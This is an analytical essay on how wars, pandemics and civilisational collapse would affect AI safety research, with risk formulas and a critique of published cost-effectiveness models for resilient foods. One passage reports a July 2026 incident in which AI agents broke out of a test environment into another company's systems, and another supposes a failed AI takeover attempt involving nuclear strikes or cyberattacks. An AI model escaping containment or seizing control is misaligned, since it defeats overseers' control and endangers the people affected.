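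A catastrophe could instead make politicians take other unlikely dangers more seriously. MacAskill doubts this, because he doesn't think the 1918 influenza made the world better prepared for Covid-19. One reader replied that the response to Covid-19, including the rapid development of vaccines, was better than it would have been without earlier pandemics. Both examples are about disease, so neither shows that a pandemic or a war would make anyone more careful about AI.

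### Why a collapse would destroy most alignment knowledge

MacAskill is pessimistic about how much a rebuilt society would know about alignment. He was considering a collapse after advanced AI, but his reasons apply at least as well to a collapse before it, when there would be less alignment research worth saving.

The first problem is storage, because nearly all alignment research exists as computer files. Solid-state drives hold data as electric charge, which leaks away, so ordinary ones may start losing data after a few years without power. Magnetic hard drives keep data for longer, but their moving parts decay, and starting them safely after decades of disuse may require a clean room. Large data centres also need cooling, maintenance and fire protection.

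If some files survived, people would still need machines to read them, and computers fail with age as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Some advanced systems won't run until they contact the owner's server to check a licence. Even with working computers, survivors would need the right drivers, operating systems and other software before they could examine an old model. MacAskill thinks they would have very little chance of switching one back on without first reinventing much of the computer industry.

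Experienced researchers also know things that were never written down, such as which training tricks work, how to interpret a model's odd behaviour, and which ideas failed and why. They pass much of this on by working together, and a collapse would kill or scatter most of them.

Readers of his argument raised good objections. Specialised drives might last if recovery took less than a century, and books are cheap to make and easy to read. One reader thought the most important technical ideas in AI would fit into a small book. Another expected historians and investors to work hard to decipher old records, because anyone who knew which technologies had succeeded the first time could make a fortune.

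A rebuilding society would have a much stronger incentive to recover chip designs and training methods than safety research. It might therefore relearn how to build advanced AI decades before anyone looked for what was known about controlling it. A small book on safety research would also leave out most of what researchers learn from experience.

MacAskill suggests three remedies:

- Archives of key alignment ideas and general science, on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal, in several places. People could read these with simple tools, and acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions.
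- Durable copies of aligned AI systems, which he admits would be technically difficult.
- Secure refuges where people could maintain advanced skills and knowledge through a catastrophe.

GitHub, a company that hosts software, has stored code in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years. Some newer methods, such as storing data in quartz glass or DNA, are less useful because survivors would need sophisticated equipment to read the data.

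A printed archive would be cheap. The AI-classified survey found 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. At 20 pages each, they would fill fewer than a hundred 500-page volumes. A selection with explanations would be more useful than the full set, because a reader who had never used a modern AI model would struggle with most of the papers.

### How much of today's work would carry over

After a moderate shock, most researchers would still be alive and copies of their papers would survive in many countries. But some researchers would leave the field, governments might abandon safety agreements, and developers might adopt methods that made earlier research less relevant. Given these losses, a reasonable guess for the carry-over, k, is 50% to 95%.

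After a collapse, k could be close to zero. Even 30% seems optimistic, because someone would have to find an archive, understand it and persuade developers to use it. Saving knowledge adds nothing if the next civilisation would have rediscovered it before needing it. An archive also wouldn't preserve today's laws, institutions or working relationships, which are much of what policy grants pay for.

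Suppose that nine in ten global catastrophes leave most industry intact, as in the earlier calculation of average u, and that the rest cause collapse. Average k is then between 45% and about 90%. In the earlier example, the gain from reducing r_N by one point would then be between 0.94 and 0.98 points, a narrower range than the previous 0.90 to 0.995. If c were 50%, the range would be 0.71 to 0.92, and protecting the knowledge would justify substantial funding.

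### When developers lose resources too

Counting only what safety organisations lose can exaggerate the harm, because AI developers would also lose staff, chips and investors. The harm depends on how much of the necessary safety work people have done by the time advanced AI arrives.

Suppose researchers do 100 units of safety work a year and advanced AI is five years away, so they will complete 500 units before it arrives. If a catastrophe halves their output but doesn't slow AI development, they complete only 250. If it also halves the speed of AI development, they have ten years and still complete 500. If AI development instead stops for three years and then resumes at its old speed, researchers working at half their old rate for all eight years complete 400.

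The safety work needed can also change. Hostile governments might give AI control of more weapons, which would require more reliable safeguards. A slower recovery in chip supply would make a sudden jump in AI ability less likely, which might make safety work easier.

The cost model in Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, can give a rough idea of how much a loss of safety work would matter. Its inputs imply an AI risk of about 5.5%. The model assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling all the work done by then would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. With logarithmic returns, each halving of the total adds back what a doubling would have removed:

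added AI risk = 5.5% × (share of bad outcomes averted per doubling) × (number of halvings)

Losing half the work therefore adds 5.5% × 3%, or about 0.17 percentage points. The table also includes 30% per doubling. This is deliberately extreme, as the model assigns only a 5% probability to values above 10%.

| Share of total safety work still done | Added AI risk at 3% per doubling | Added AI risk at 30% per doubling |
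|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03 points | 0.25 points |
| 75% | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |
| 50% | 0.17 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 0.55 points | 5.5 points |

These numbers are illustrative. They measure the work completed before advanced AI arrives, so a temporary loss does less harm than a permanent one. If the field shrinks by half for two years, then recovers and otherwise works at a steady rate, it completes 90% of the work it would have done if advanced AI is ten years away. If advanced AI is four years away, it completes 75%, so the same interruption removes 2.5 times as large a share of the work.

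The loss matters only if the catastrophe happens. With c at 10%, halving the total adds about 0.017 percentage points to long-run risk at 3% per doubling and 0.17 points at 30%. By comparison, halving u in the earlier example lowered long-run risk by 0.21 points. Losing safety resources is therefore a minor reason to prevent catastrophes under the model's assumption, and a substantial one only if research is much more effective than that.

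The loss of safety work also explains only part of the difference between r_N and r_C in that example, where AI risk rose from 10% to 15% after a catastrophe. Halving the safety work would raise the 10% risk by 0.3 percentage points at the lower rate and 3 points at the higher one. Hostility between countries or worse government would have to account for the rest.

A higher return on research makes both catastrophe mitigation and direct AI work more valuable, so it does not favour mitigation. At either rate of return, doubling the total amount of safety work would gain about nine times as much as removing a 10% chance of losing half of it, even if a catastrophe would erase all the benefit of the doubling. Mitigation could still be the better use of money if it were much cheaper, and it has other benefits. But a funder who thinks safety research is extremely effective already has a strong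 reason to pay for it directly.

The formula fails for a true collapse because, under logarithmic returns, the added risk grows without limit as the remaining work approaches zero, and a probability cannot exceed 1. After a collapse, k and the amount of new safety work the rebuilt society does are better guides.

### Three smaller shocks

In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a charitable fund that gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many organisations had to return grants they had received since 11 August. The organisations that survived became more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and in 2024 people in the field still said money was scarce relative to the number of good projects.

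The field kept growing after FTX failed. A trend fitted to data from 2022 predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the later count found 620. Although some of the difference may come from a more complete list of organisations, the figures show no sign of lasting damage. But they don't show that safety organisations could survive a general financial crash, because FTX's failure ruined only one donor and the others stayed rich.

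Covid-19 disrupted the working lives of safety researchers rather than their funding. Growth in technical safety research sped up around 2020, and nine of the 70 groups and individual researchers on the 2025 list started in 2021, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. Most of the work needs only a laptop and an internet connection, which researchers still had during the pandemic. But Anthropic also started in 2021, and it soon became a leading developer as well as an employer of safety researchers. The pandemic did not hold back safety research, but it gave safety researchers no obvious advantage over developers.

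The third shock came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laboratories paused some training afterwards, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is about a seventh of the field in the 2025 count, although such work only partly overlaps with alignment research. The shock both slowed developers and increased protective work, which is the best combination for safety.

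A war or pandemic would be unlikely to repeat this, because it would not reveal a fault in the developers' own systems. The July incident also showed how few outsiders were ready to help. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. During a pandemic, the investigation could have stopped if those three people had fallen ill.

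### Preparing to keep operating

Most small organisations are poorly prepared for disasters. In an Australian study of community service organisations, half of respondents thought severe damage to their premises would stop them operating for at least a week, according to SACOSS's *How to build emergency preparedness and disaster resilience*. NCOSS's *Organisational resilience, not mere survival* adds that a quarter expected to close for good after an extreme weather event. Safety researchers can work from home more easily than people who run shelters or clinics, so losing an office would matter less to them than losing a grant or access to their files and models.

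The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods, has tried to prepare its own staff as well as the world. In 2020 it wrote a crisis plan, including a version that fits on a folded sheet of paper, and began rehearsing emergencies such as volcanic eruptions and solar storms. It later added phone alerts for staff and a live map of their locations. It also developed a 15-minute procedure for choosing among four alert levels, which range from working as normal to having the whole organisation work on the crisis.

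ALLFED used the plan when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its response team met within hours and chose the plan's second-highest level, which assigns a small group to the emergency while everyone else keeps working. Five people took charge of the response, planning, communications, logistics and contact with other organisations. They tracked the effects on grain and fertiliser supplies and discussed when to advise staff to leave major NATO cities. ALLFED also sought volunteers outside those cities who could help if a global catastrophe happened.

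ALLFED wrote the case study about itself roughly three weeks into the response. It shows that a small nonprofit can reorganise quickly while its phones and computers work. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear war, because ALLFED had never used its highest alert level and the plan relied on phones and online workspaces. ALLFED was also spending much of its energy raising money for the following year, which it said took time from its main work.

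An AI safety organisation could copy the cheap parts of this plan. It could name deputies for its senior researchers, keep some staff in another region, and print its most important findings and its staff's contact details. It could also agree with developers in advance on how outside researchers would keep access to models in an emergency.

Financial reserves would cost far more than printing an archive and paying someone to choose its contents. A nonprofit with 30 staff who each cost $250,000 a year would need $7.5 million to operate for a year without new grants. The money should be in cash or government bonds, since AI shares might fall in the same crisis. For a funder with $10 million, that is most of the budget, so it would make sense only for an organisation whose staff would be very hard to replace.

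## Catastrophes that come after advanced AI

The tree used so far ends when advanced AI arrives safely. A war or pandemic could still wreck civilisation after that. If it also destroyed the AI systems and the factories that supply them, the survivors' descendants would eventually have to rebuild advanced AI and face its dangers again.

MacAskill set out this argument in late 2025, in an essay called *Rerunning the Time of Perils*. The "time of perils" is a hypothetical period, including the present, in which existential risk is unusually high. He considers the effect of a setback, a catastrophe that puts civilisation's technology back by at least 100 years. He calls the added danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth condemned to push the same boulder uphill for ever. The essay is a working draft that he wrote in about a day with a lot of help from AI, and most of its probabilities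 are illustrative.

MacAskill admits that his case for expecting worse values after a catastrophe isn't very strong. He finds the problem of having to go through the time of perils again "very crisp" by comparison.

### The cost of one setback

Let p be the probability of existential catastrophe, from any cause, during one run through the time of perils. Let q be the probability that a setback follows if humanity survives that run. If the second run is as dangerous as the first, then

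total risk = p + (1−p)·q·p

The Sisyphus risk is the chance that humanity survives the first run, suffers a setback and then loses its future in the second run. MacAskill takes the risk in each run from Toby Ord's total of about 17% and supposes that the chance of a setback after surviving the first run is 10%. The Sisyphus risk is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which raises total risk to about 18.4%.

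The effect is proportionally much larger for disasters that rarely kill everyone. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after advanced AI arrives, and the second run carries a 10% risk, this adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, for a total of 0.6%, six times the direct figure. For pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback would add one point to Ord's 3.3%.

MacAskill's 5% looks high for arsenals of today's size. At the Founders Pledge estimate of about 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 30 years after advanced AI arrives is 26%. To reach 5%, about one in five such wars would have to set technology back a century. The figure is easier to defend if AI first leads to an arms race that greatly enlarges the arsenals.

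A setback after advanced AI does more harm to the long-run future than an equally severe catastrophe before it. A war in 2030 would postpone a danger that humanity had to face anyway, so the earlier prevention formula subtracts r_N. After a safe transition, humanity no longer has that danger ahead of it, so there is nothing to subtract. Suppose that AI is the only existential danger, that it carries a 10% risk on every attempt and that civilisation always recovers. Reducing the chance of the earlier war by one percentage point then leaves long-run risk unchanged, while reducing q, the chance of the later setback, by one point lowers long-run risk by 0.09 points. Preventing the later setback cannot raise long-run risk in this model, because humanity has already come through the transition safely and repeating it could only add risk.

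MacAskill's formula leaves out the chance that survivors never rebuild. If that chance is 5%, long-run risk after a setback is 14.5% instead of 10%, and the nuclear contribution rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 percentage points.

### When setbacks can repeat

A rebuilt civilisation could suffer another setback after its own safe transition. Let E be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, counted from the start of a run. It suffers one during that run with probability p. With probability (1−p)·q it survives but has a setback, which puts it back at the start with the same eventual risk, E. So

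E = p + (1−p)·q·E

Moving the terms with E to one side gives

E = p / (1 − (1−p)·q)

With p at 17% and q at 10%, E is 18.5%, barely more than the result for one setback. The average number of runs is 1/(1 − (1−p)·q), or about 1.09. If q were 50% and p were small, civilisation would need about two runs on average, and E would be nearly double p. As q approaches 100%, so does E, because civilisation keeps repeating the dangerous period until one attempt ends in disaster.

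The formula also shows which probability is more worth reducing. A small cut in p lowers E in proportion to 1−q, and an equal cut in q lowers it in proportion to p·(1−p). Therefore

value of a point off q ÷ value of a point off p = p·(1−p)/(1−q)

When p and q are both 10%, this ratio is 0.09/0.90, or one tenth. Cutting p by one percentage point lowers eventual risk by about 1.09 points, while the same cut to q lowers it by about 0.11. Cutting p has the larger effect because every run carries the risk p, while q only affects the chance of another run.

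The table gives the value of a point off p as a multiple of the value of a point off q.

| Risk in one run, p | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The order reverses when p·(1−p) is greater than 1−q. If p is 10%, q must be above 91% for this to happen. Since p·(1−p) is at most 0.25, a point off p is worth more whenever q is below 75%.

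However, cutting p and q by the same number of percentage points may not be equally hard. One reader suggested comparing proportional cuts, such as 1% off each probability. With p and q both at 10%, cutting p still does ten times as much good as cutting q. But on this measure, cutting q does more good once q passes about 53%, a much less extreme value.

The repeated formula also assumes that work that lowers p today lowers it on every later run, although a collapse would probably destroy most alignment knowledge. If today's work helped only the first run, lowering p by one percentage point would gain 0.99 points instead of 1.09. With q at 50%, it would gain 0.91 instead of 1.65, so preserving the knowledge would be worth much more.

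### How a setback could happen

MacAskill regards engineered pandemics as one of the most plausible causes of collapse. Even a very deadly pathogen would have trouble reaching remote islanders, Antarctic researchers and submarine crews, so it would probably leave some survivors. AI might let many people design such pathogens long before society could protect itself against them.

A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, especially in the Southern Hemisphere. A failed AI takeover is another possible cause of such a catastrophe. AI systems might try to seize control and fail, perhaps because other AI systems helped people resist, but only after nuclear strikes or cyberattacks had destroyed most of the power grid.

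In the slowest route, a popular movement gets advanced AI banned completely after several narrow escapes, while birth rates stay low. The population shrinks, and industries and universities gradually close for lack of people. By 2400, a few hundred million people remain and can no longer make advanced chips. MacAskill calls this scenario more speculative. One reader doubted that the population would keep falling, because groups with many children would make up a growing share of it. The ban would also have to hold everywhere for centuries, even though any country that broke it could gain a large advantage.

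The argument gives little extra weight to climate change. As another reader pointed out, a society with aligned superintelligence could almost certainly solve it, so setbacks from climate change would mostly come before advanced AI.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent a setback

All of this assumes that people with a safe superintelligence would fail to protect themselves with it. Carl Shulman gave reasons to expect them to succeed in a 2022 comment, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Time of perils*. He argued that cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Advanced technology would protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, and local production would let industry regrow after a disruption. Aligned AI would block attacks by misaligned AI and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman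 thought it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe would approach zero within a few centuries.

MacAskill thinks the objection overestimates how quickly and completely such protection would arrive. Several countries or companies might control superintelligent systems and distrust one another. AI could improve disease surveillance but also make biological weapons cheaper and wars escalate faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related argument that aligned superintelligence could solve some, but not all, of the problems created by rapid progress. One commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that he states his reply clearly but doesn't argue for it much.

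Shulman's optimism and MacAskill's 10% can be reconciled, because even a small annual risk adds up over a few centuries. If the chance of a setback is 0.1% a year for 100 years, q is about 9.5%, but if it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every ten years, q is only about 1.5%. Someone who agrees with everything on Shulman's list can therefore still think q is substantial if they expect the defences to spread slowly.

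Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, objected more specifically that pandemics can't kill robots, which need mines and electricity but not farms, and that a few AI systems could hold the expertise of almost every profession. He thought a pandemic would probably have to strike before robots reached human level to cause a setback, so MacAskill's 10% figures might be much too high. He also thought survivors could very likely preserve a superintelligent system. They could run it on existing computers for the first couple of decades, and meanwhile use its advice to move its files to more durable storage and make replacement parts.

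This is a good reason to lower the estimate for pandemics once capable robots are common. It applies less to nuclear war, which could destroy the computers, mines and power stations along with the people. It doesn't apply if the survivors blame AI for the disaster and refuse to switch it on.

Settlements in space would give more lasting protection, because a disaster in one place need not reach the others. MacAskill points out that energy use could double about 40 times before civilisation needed to expand beyond the solar system, which would take 40 years even at one doubling a year. This doesn't show that the protection must come late, because people might build independent settlements well before they ran out of energy.

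### Where the first run ends

The value of q also depends on when one starts counting. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt noticed that MacAskill had first placed the end of the run at "robust existential security", which requires both stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Most of MacAskill's essay instead discusses catastrophes after AGI arrives. Once the world had reached robust security, there would be much less reason to expect a setback.

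MacAskill agreed that this was a mistake. He now ends the first run when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expects to happen before global governance is good. Cotton-Barratt was unsure that alignment would come first. If good governance came first, countries might be able to slow down and work carefully on the harder parts of alignment, and q would be smaller because little danger would remain afterwards.

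The correction makes it harder to classify a failed AI takeover as a catastrophe that comes after advanced AI. An attempt by AI systems to seize power is evidence that nobody has fully solved alignment, so most such attempts would happen during the first run. A funder should still count the damage, but not as a setback after a safe transition. MacAskill also accepts that alignment can be partly solved, and that losing a partial solution would still be very harmful.

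Cotton-Barratt thinks that losing even ten years of progress could force civilisation to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that such losses are more likely than losses of a century. If people aligned superintelligence in 2045, a war in 2050 that set technology back ten years could mean they had to solve alignment again. But a war in 2200 that set technology back 100 years would leave them with the technology of 2100, which already included aligned AI. A commenter called OscarD therefore proposed defining a setback by whether it destroys every aligned superintelligence. This definition fits the argument better than a fixed number of years, and it includes disasters too small to meet the 100-year definition.

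### How dangerous the second attempt would be

Surviving the first run is some evidence that the second will be safer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each run fails half the time, and an 80% chance that it is easy and never fails. The risk on the first run is 10%. A success makes it more likely that alignment is easy, so the risk on the second run falls to about 5.6%. A reader of the essay raised this point in general terms, and MacAskill agreed that it makes the risk from alignment lower on the second run than on the first.

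He added that it also reduces the value of AI safety work now. If alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail whatever anyone does, more research can't change the result. Another reader replied that other catastrophes deserve more attention if alignment is sure to succeed. Avoiding pandemics depends more on repeated luck, so having avoided one is weaker evidence that we will avoid the next. MacAskill concludes that biological risk is more important relative to AI than it first appears.

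Other factors could make the second attempt more dangerous. MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, although he calls this a low bar. A society that started again would therefore probably do worse. If AI risk is 5% on the first attempt and 20% on the second, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points of risk, which is 40% of the original AI risk.

Matt Putz leaned toward the opposite view. Unlike survivors of a collapse before advanced AI, people rebuilding after such a setback would know early on that an earlier civilisation had reached something like AGI, and he expects this to change how they govern it. But investors would also know which technologies pay off, so the second attempt could move much faster.

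### When to spend the money

Cotton-Barratt judged the practical conclusions to be "directionally correct, but maybe not a huge deal". The formulas support that judgment unless q is large. They increase the estimated value of resilience and of work on pandemics and nuclear war, but lowering p by one percentage point is usually still worth as much as lowering q by several. If direct AI work is the cheapest way to lower p, it usually remains the better option per percentage point.

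The argument also supports today's food plans less strongly than it supports resilience in general. Plans that a nonprofit writes in 2026 will help after a later setback only if people still have them and could not easily have made better ones. A society with superintelligent researchers could probably produce better plans with very little effort. Printed archives, refuges that can keep advanced skills alive, and treaties that reduce nuclear arsenals are more likely to still be useful.

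The funder could instead save the $10 million and spend it on reducing Sisyphus risk after a safe transition to advanced AI. If advanced AI were the last great danger, money left over after the transition could do little to reduce long-run risk, so it would make sense to spend it beforehand. A disaster after the transition would also threaten a future with more expected value, because humanity would already have survived one danger. If AI carries a 10% risk, surviving it raises the expected value of the future by about 11%, and if the risk is 50%, surviving it doubles that value.

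Saving the money makes sense only if it would reduce long-run risk more than spending it now. With p and q both at 10%, the saved money would need to take ten percentage points off q for every point it could take off p today. Investment growth might provide some of that advantage, especially if AI makes the economy grow very quickly. But one reader noted that aligned AI would probably create enormous resources for everyone, and other donors or governments could then pay for the cheapest protection without the funder's help. The money would also have to be spent before the setback, because a collapse that destroyed other wealth would probably destroy the savings too.

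MacAskill sees a modest argument here for concentrating power over AI. If one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading system, fewer governments could start a world war, and q would be lower. He acknowledges that a malevolent or incompetent coalition could make the future permanently terrible, which would raise p. Trying to create a trusted coalition could also cause the war it was meant to prevent. One reader warned that nuclear-armed states might attack before a rival gained permanent control, even if they believed its AI would be benevolent.

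## The published cost comparisons with AI safety

The earlier estimate of the harm from lost safety work used figures on AI research from a 2022 study by Denkenberger and colleagues. That study uses a single model to compare how much resilient foods and AI safety protect humanity's long-run future per dollar. It finds that foods protect more, by a factor of between 4 and 400, depending mostly on how much money they have already received. A companion study on living without electricity and industry got a similar but weaker result.

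### Inside the simulation

The study uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to produce a spread of possible answers.

The main threat to the food supply is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from burning cities could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores about six months of food. The study cites an estimate that about 90% of those who survived the war itself would then die. But most factories would still work, so people could turn wood into sugar, feed bacteria on natural gas or build simple greenhouses in the tropics. The money would pay for research, pilot plants and response plans. These would also help in a smaller shock that cut the world's food production by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or a new crop disease.

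The paper runs the model with two sets of inputs. David Denkenberger chose the S inputs, taking several from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the E inputs.

| Average input | S | E |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-run value lost if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by the food programme | 30% | 20% |
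| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-run value lost if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss averted by the food programme | 30% | 30% |
| Years the plans stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |

The S figure for nuclear war starts from a study of how either country might launch by mistake, and is then lowered because that has not happened in 47 years. The E figure starts from 77 years without a nuclear war. Both fall further as the model includes more years of peace. Neither covers a war with China, so the authors consider them low.

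"Long-run value lost" covers more than failure to rebuild, because the survey covered every way a war could reduce humanity's potential, including worse values that people might later build into advanced AI. In the tree's notation, this loss is u + (1−u)·r_C − r_N.

### The AI half

The AI half adapts an earlier model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It estimates AI risk in two ways. The first multiplies total existential risk over the next century, 16% on average, by AI's share of it. The paper gives the average share as 26%, but that is the median of its distribution, and the mean is about 29%. This method puts AI risk at about 4.5%. The second estimates AI risk directly, at 7% or 8%. With two-thirds of the weight on the first method, the combined estimate is about 5.5%.

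In the model, the field has about 500 people, and doubling it would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006% for each added researcher. The first added researcher averts about 1.4 times that average because returns are logarithmic. Hiring one person now eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, including the person hired. A whole career costs $6 million.

Some of these inputs favor AI safety. The model counts only one salary as a cost to the donor, though the paper notes that the additional recruits would need salaries too. The model also assumes a field of 500 people, while the 2025 count was 1,100. With that many already at work, another researcher would avert less than half as much as the model assumes.

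### Multiplying the averages by hand

The averages allow a rough comparison of food planning for nuclear war with hiring AI safety researchers. $10 million pays for 1.7 AI safety careers, which bring in 3.8 researchers. Together they avert about 0.033% of the bad outcomes from AI. Since AI risk is 5.5%, this protects about 0.0018 percentage points of the long-run future's value.

For foods, the S inputs give a 12% chance of war during the 20 years in which the plans are useful. If a war reduces long-run value by 42%, the expected loss is 5.0 points. The programme averts 30% of this, or 1.5 points, for $80 million, so each $10 million averts about 0.19 points. The same calculation with the E inputs gives 0.13 points. Foods are therefore about 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety with the S inputs and 70 times with the E inputs.

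Foods come out ahead mainly because the model assumes that $80 million would remove 30% of the damage from nuclear war, while doubling the AI safety field, which would cost $3 billion at $6 million a career, would remove only 3% of the damage from AI. Nobody has tested either assumption. The size of the two risks matters little here, since with the S inputs nuclear war threatens 5.0 points of long-run value and AI threatens 5.5. If doubling safety research would avert 30% of the bad outcomes from AI, both of these ratios would be a tenth as large.

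### Why the printed ratios are lower

The study reports that, averaged over the whole programme, foods are 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety with S and 10 times with E. These ratios are well below the hand calculation, even though they also include the benefit from 10% shortfalls, which should raise them.

When uncertain quantities are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Multiplying the averages suggests that preparing a year earlier is worth 0.19% of long-run value with S and 0.007% with E, close to the paper's 0.2% and 0.008%, so the multiplication is not the problem.

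The model divides by field size and by cost, so a few low draws of either can raise the averages a great deal. For example, if the AI safety field is equally likely to have 10 people or 990, its average size is 500. But the average value of an extra researcher is about 25 times the value in a field of 500, because an extra researcher matters so much more in a field of 10.

Adjusting for the spread in programme costs raises the food averages by only 40% to 60%, to about 0.6 points per $10 million with S, including the 10% shortfalls, and 0.2 points with E. The printed ratios of 20 and 10 therefore require an AI average of 0.02 or 0.03 points, over ten times the hand-calculated figure. The paper's range for AI is 0.00002 points at the 5th percentile to 0.01 at the 95th. An average of 0.02 or 0.03 points is higher than at least 95% of the draws, which is possible only if a few very large draws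 make up most of it.

Field size probably causes those draws. The model uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) for field size, with 5% of draws below 90 people and 5% above 1,000. About one draw in 40 from that distribution is below zero. If the software accepts draws very close to zero, the estimated value of an extra researcher becomes almost infinite.

Fields of 10 or 50 people would not explain the gap, because without any draws below one person, the average value of an extra researcher is only about 1.7 times the value in a field of 500. A single draw of one-thousandth of a person, among 32,000 draws, would add 16 times the value in a field of 500 to the average. Near-zero draws are therefore the most likely reason for the high AI average, although some other step in the software could be responsible. Running the model again with a minimum field size would show whether they are the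 cause. With a minimum of one person, the ratios for the whole programme should rise to about 180 with S and 60 with E, so the apparent flaw makes the results less favourable to the paper's conclusion.

### Results at different levels of funding

| Money for foods | S: foods compared with AI safety | S: confidence that foods are better | E: foods compared with AI safety | E: confidence that foods are better |
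|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The large differences between the rows come from logarithmic returns. Donors and volunteers had put less than $1 million into preparing resilient foods. A dollar added when total spending is $1 million does 100 times as much as a dollar added at $100 million, and about 22 times as much as the average dollar in between. The ratios of 400 and 100 therefore apply only while the work has almost no funding. If total spending reached $5 million, they would fall to about 80 and 20.

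A confidence of 84% means that foods did better in 84% of the simulated draws. This differs from the probability that foods really are better, because it depends on the model's structure and input ranges being right. Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the model and its theory "significantly reduces our overall confidence". Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who evaluated the study, warned that policymakers might mistake such a percentage for an experimental result.

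The paper also tested how many inputs had to be pessimistic before AI safety came out ahead, setting each one to its 5th or 95th percentile, whichever was less favourable to foods. With S, it took three changes: a yearly chance of war of 0.0048%, a loss of 0.005% from a 10% shortfall, and only 3% of the nuclear loss averted. Foods were then 0.22 times as cost-effective as AI safety. With E, it took five changes, and the ratio fell to 0.44.

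The result is less robust than this suggests, because the test uses the next dollar, where the ratio starts at 400 or 100 in favour of foods. At the 100 millionth dollar, a single change would reverse the result with E, because lowering the yearly chance of war from 0.5% to the test's 0.018% would cut the ratio from 4 to less than 0.2. With S, it would take two changes, such as plans that stay useful for five years and a programme that costs $190 million.

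### Living without electricity and industry

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to solar storms, cyberattacks, extreme pandemics and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable power grids over much of a continent. Without electricity, factories would stop making fertiliser and pumps would stop delivering fuel. Protecting the grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion in the United States alone, so the study examines a much cheaper backup plan.

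*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a 2019 draft by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, estimates that about $5 million would buy ten shortwave radio stations able to reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print instructions. Four-fifths of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The instructions would explain how to make water safe, build hand tools for farming and hitch a horse or an ox to a car. With testing and government planning, the total would be $30 million to $50 million.

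This study also used two sets of inputs, which differed far more than those in the food study. Model 1 drew on a poll of the audience after a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference. Sandberg supplied the inputs for Model 2.

| Average for a global loss of industry | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-run value lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
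| Next dollar compared with AI safety | 5,000 times | 20 times |
| Average dollar compared with AI safety | 100 times | 0.2 times |
| Last dollar compared with AI safety | 20 times | 0.05 times |

When the first three rows are multiplied together, the results differ by a factor of about 100. Most of that difference comes from the estimates of how much good the plan would do, which a conference audience is poorly placed to judge. The poll was also crude, offering ranges such as "10% to 100%" for the loss. Half of the respondents chose that range, and their answers were all recorded as 30%.

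Both models gave about 99% or higher confidence that the plan beats AI safety for the next dollar. For the last dollar, confidence was 88% in Model 1 and 50% in Model 2. Reversing the next-dollar result took seven pessimistic inputs in Model 1 and four in Model 2. A reader of the draft objected to a claim of "99%-100% confidence", and the reply agreed that the figure should be presented as the model's result.

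Model 2 also shows that the ratio and the confidence can favour different options. Averaged over the programme, the backup plan beats AI safety in 76% of draws, yet AI safety does five times as much good on average, because it usually achieves little in the simulation but occasionally achieves an enormous amount. A funder who wants to lower long-run risk as much as possible on average should follow the ratio. The authors consider the confidence more robust, which is reasonable if draws with implausibly small AI safety fields are inflating the average.

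### Whether a nuclear war would cost 42% of the future

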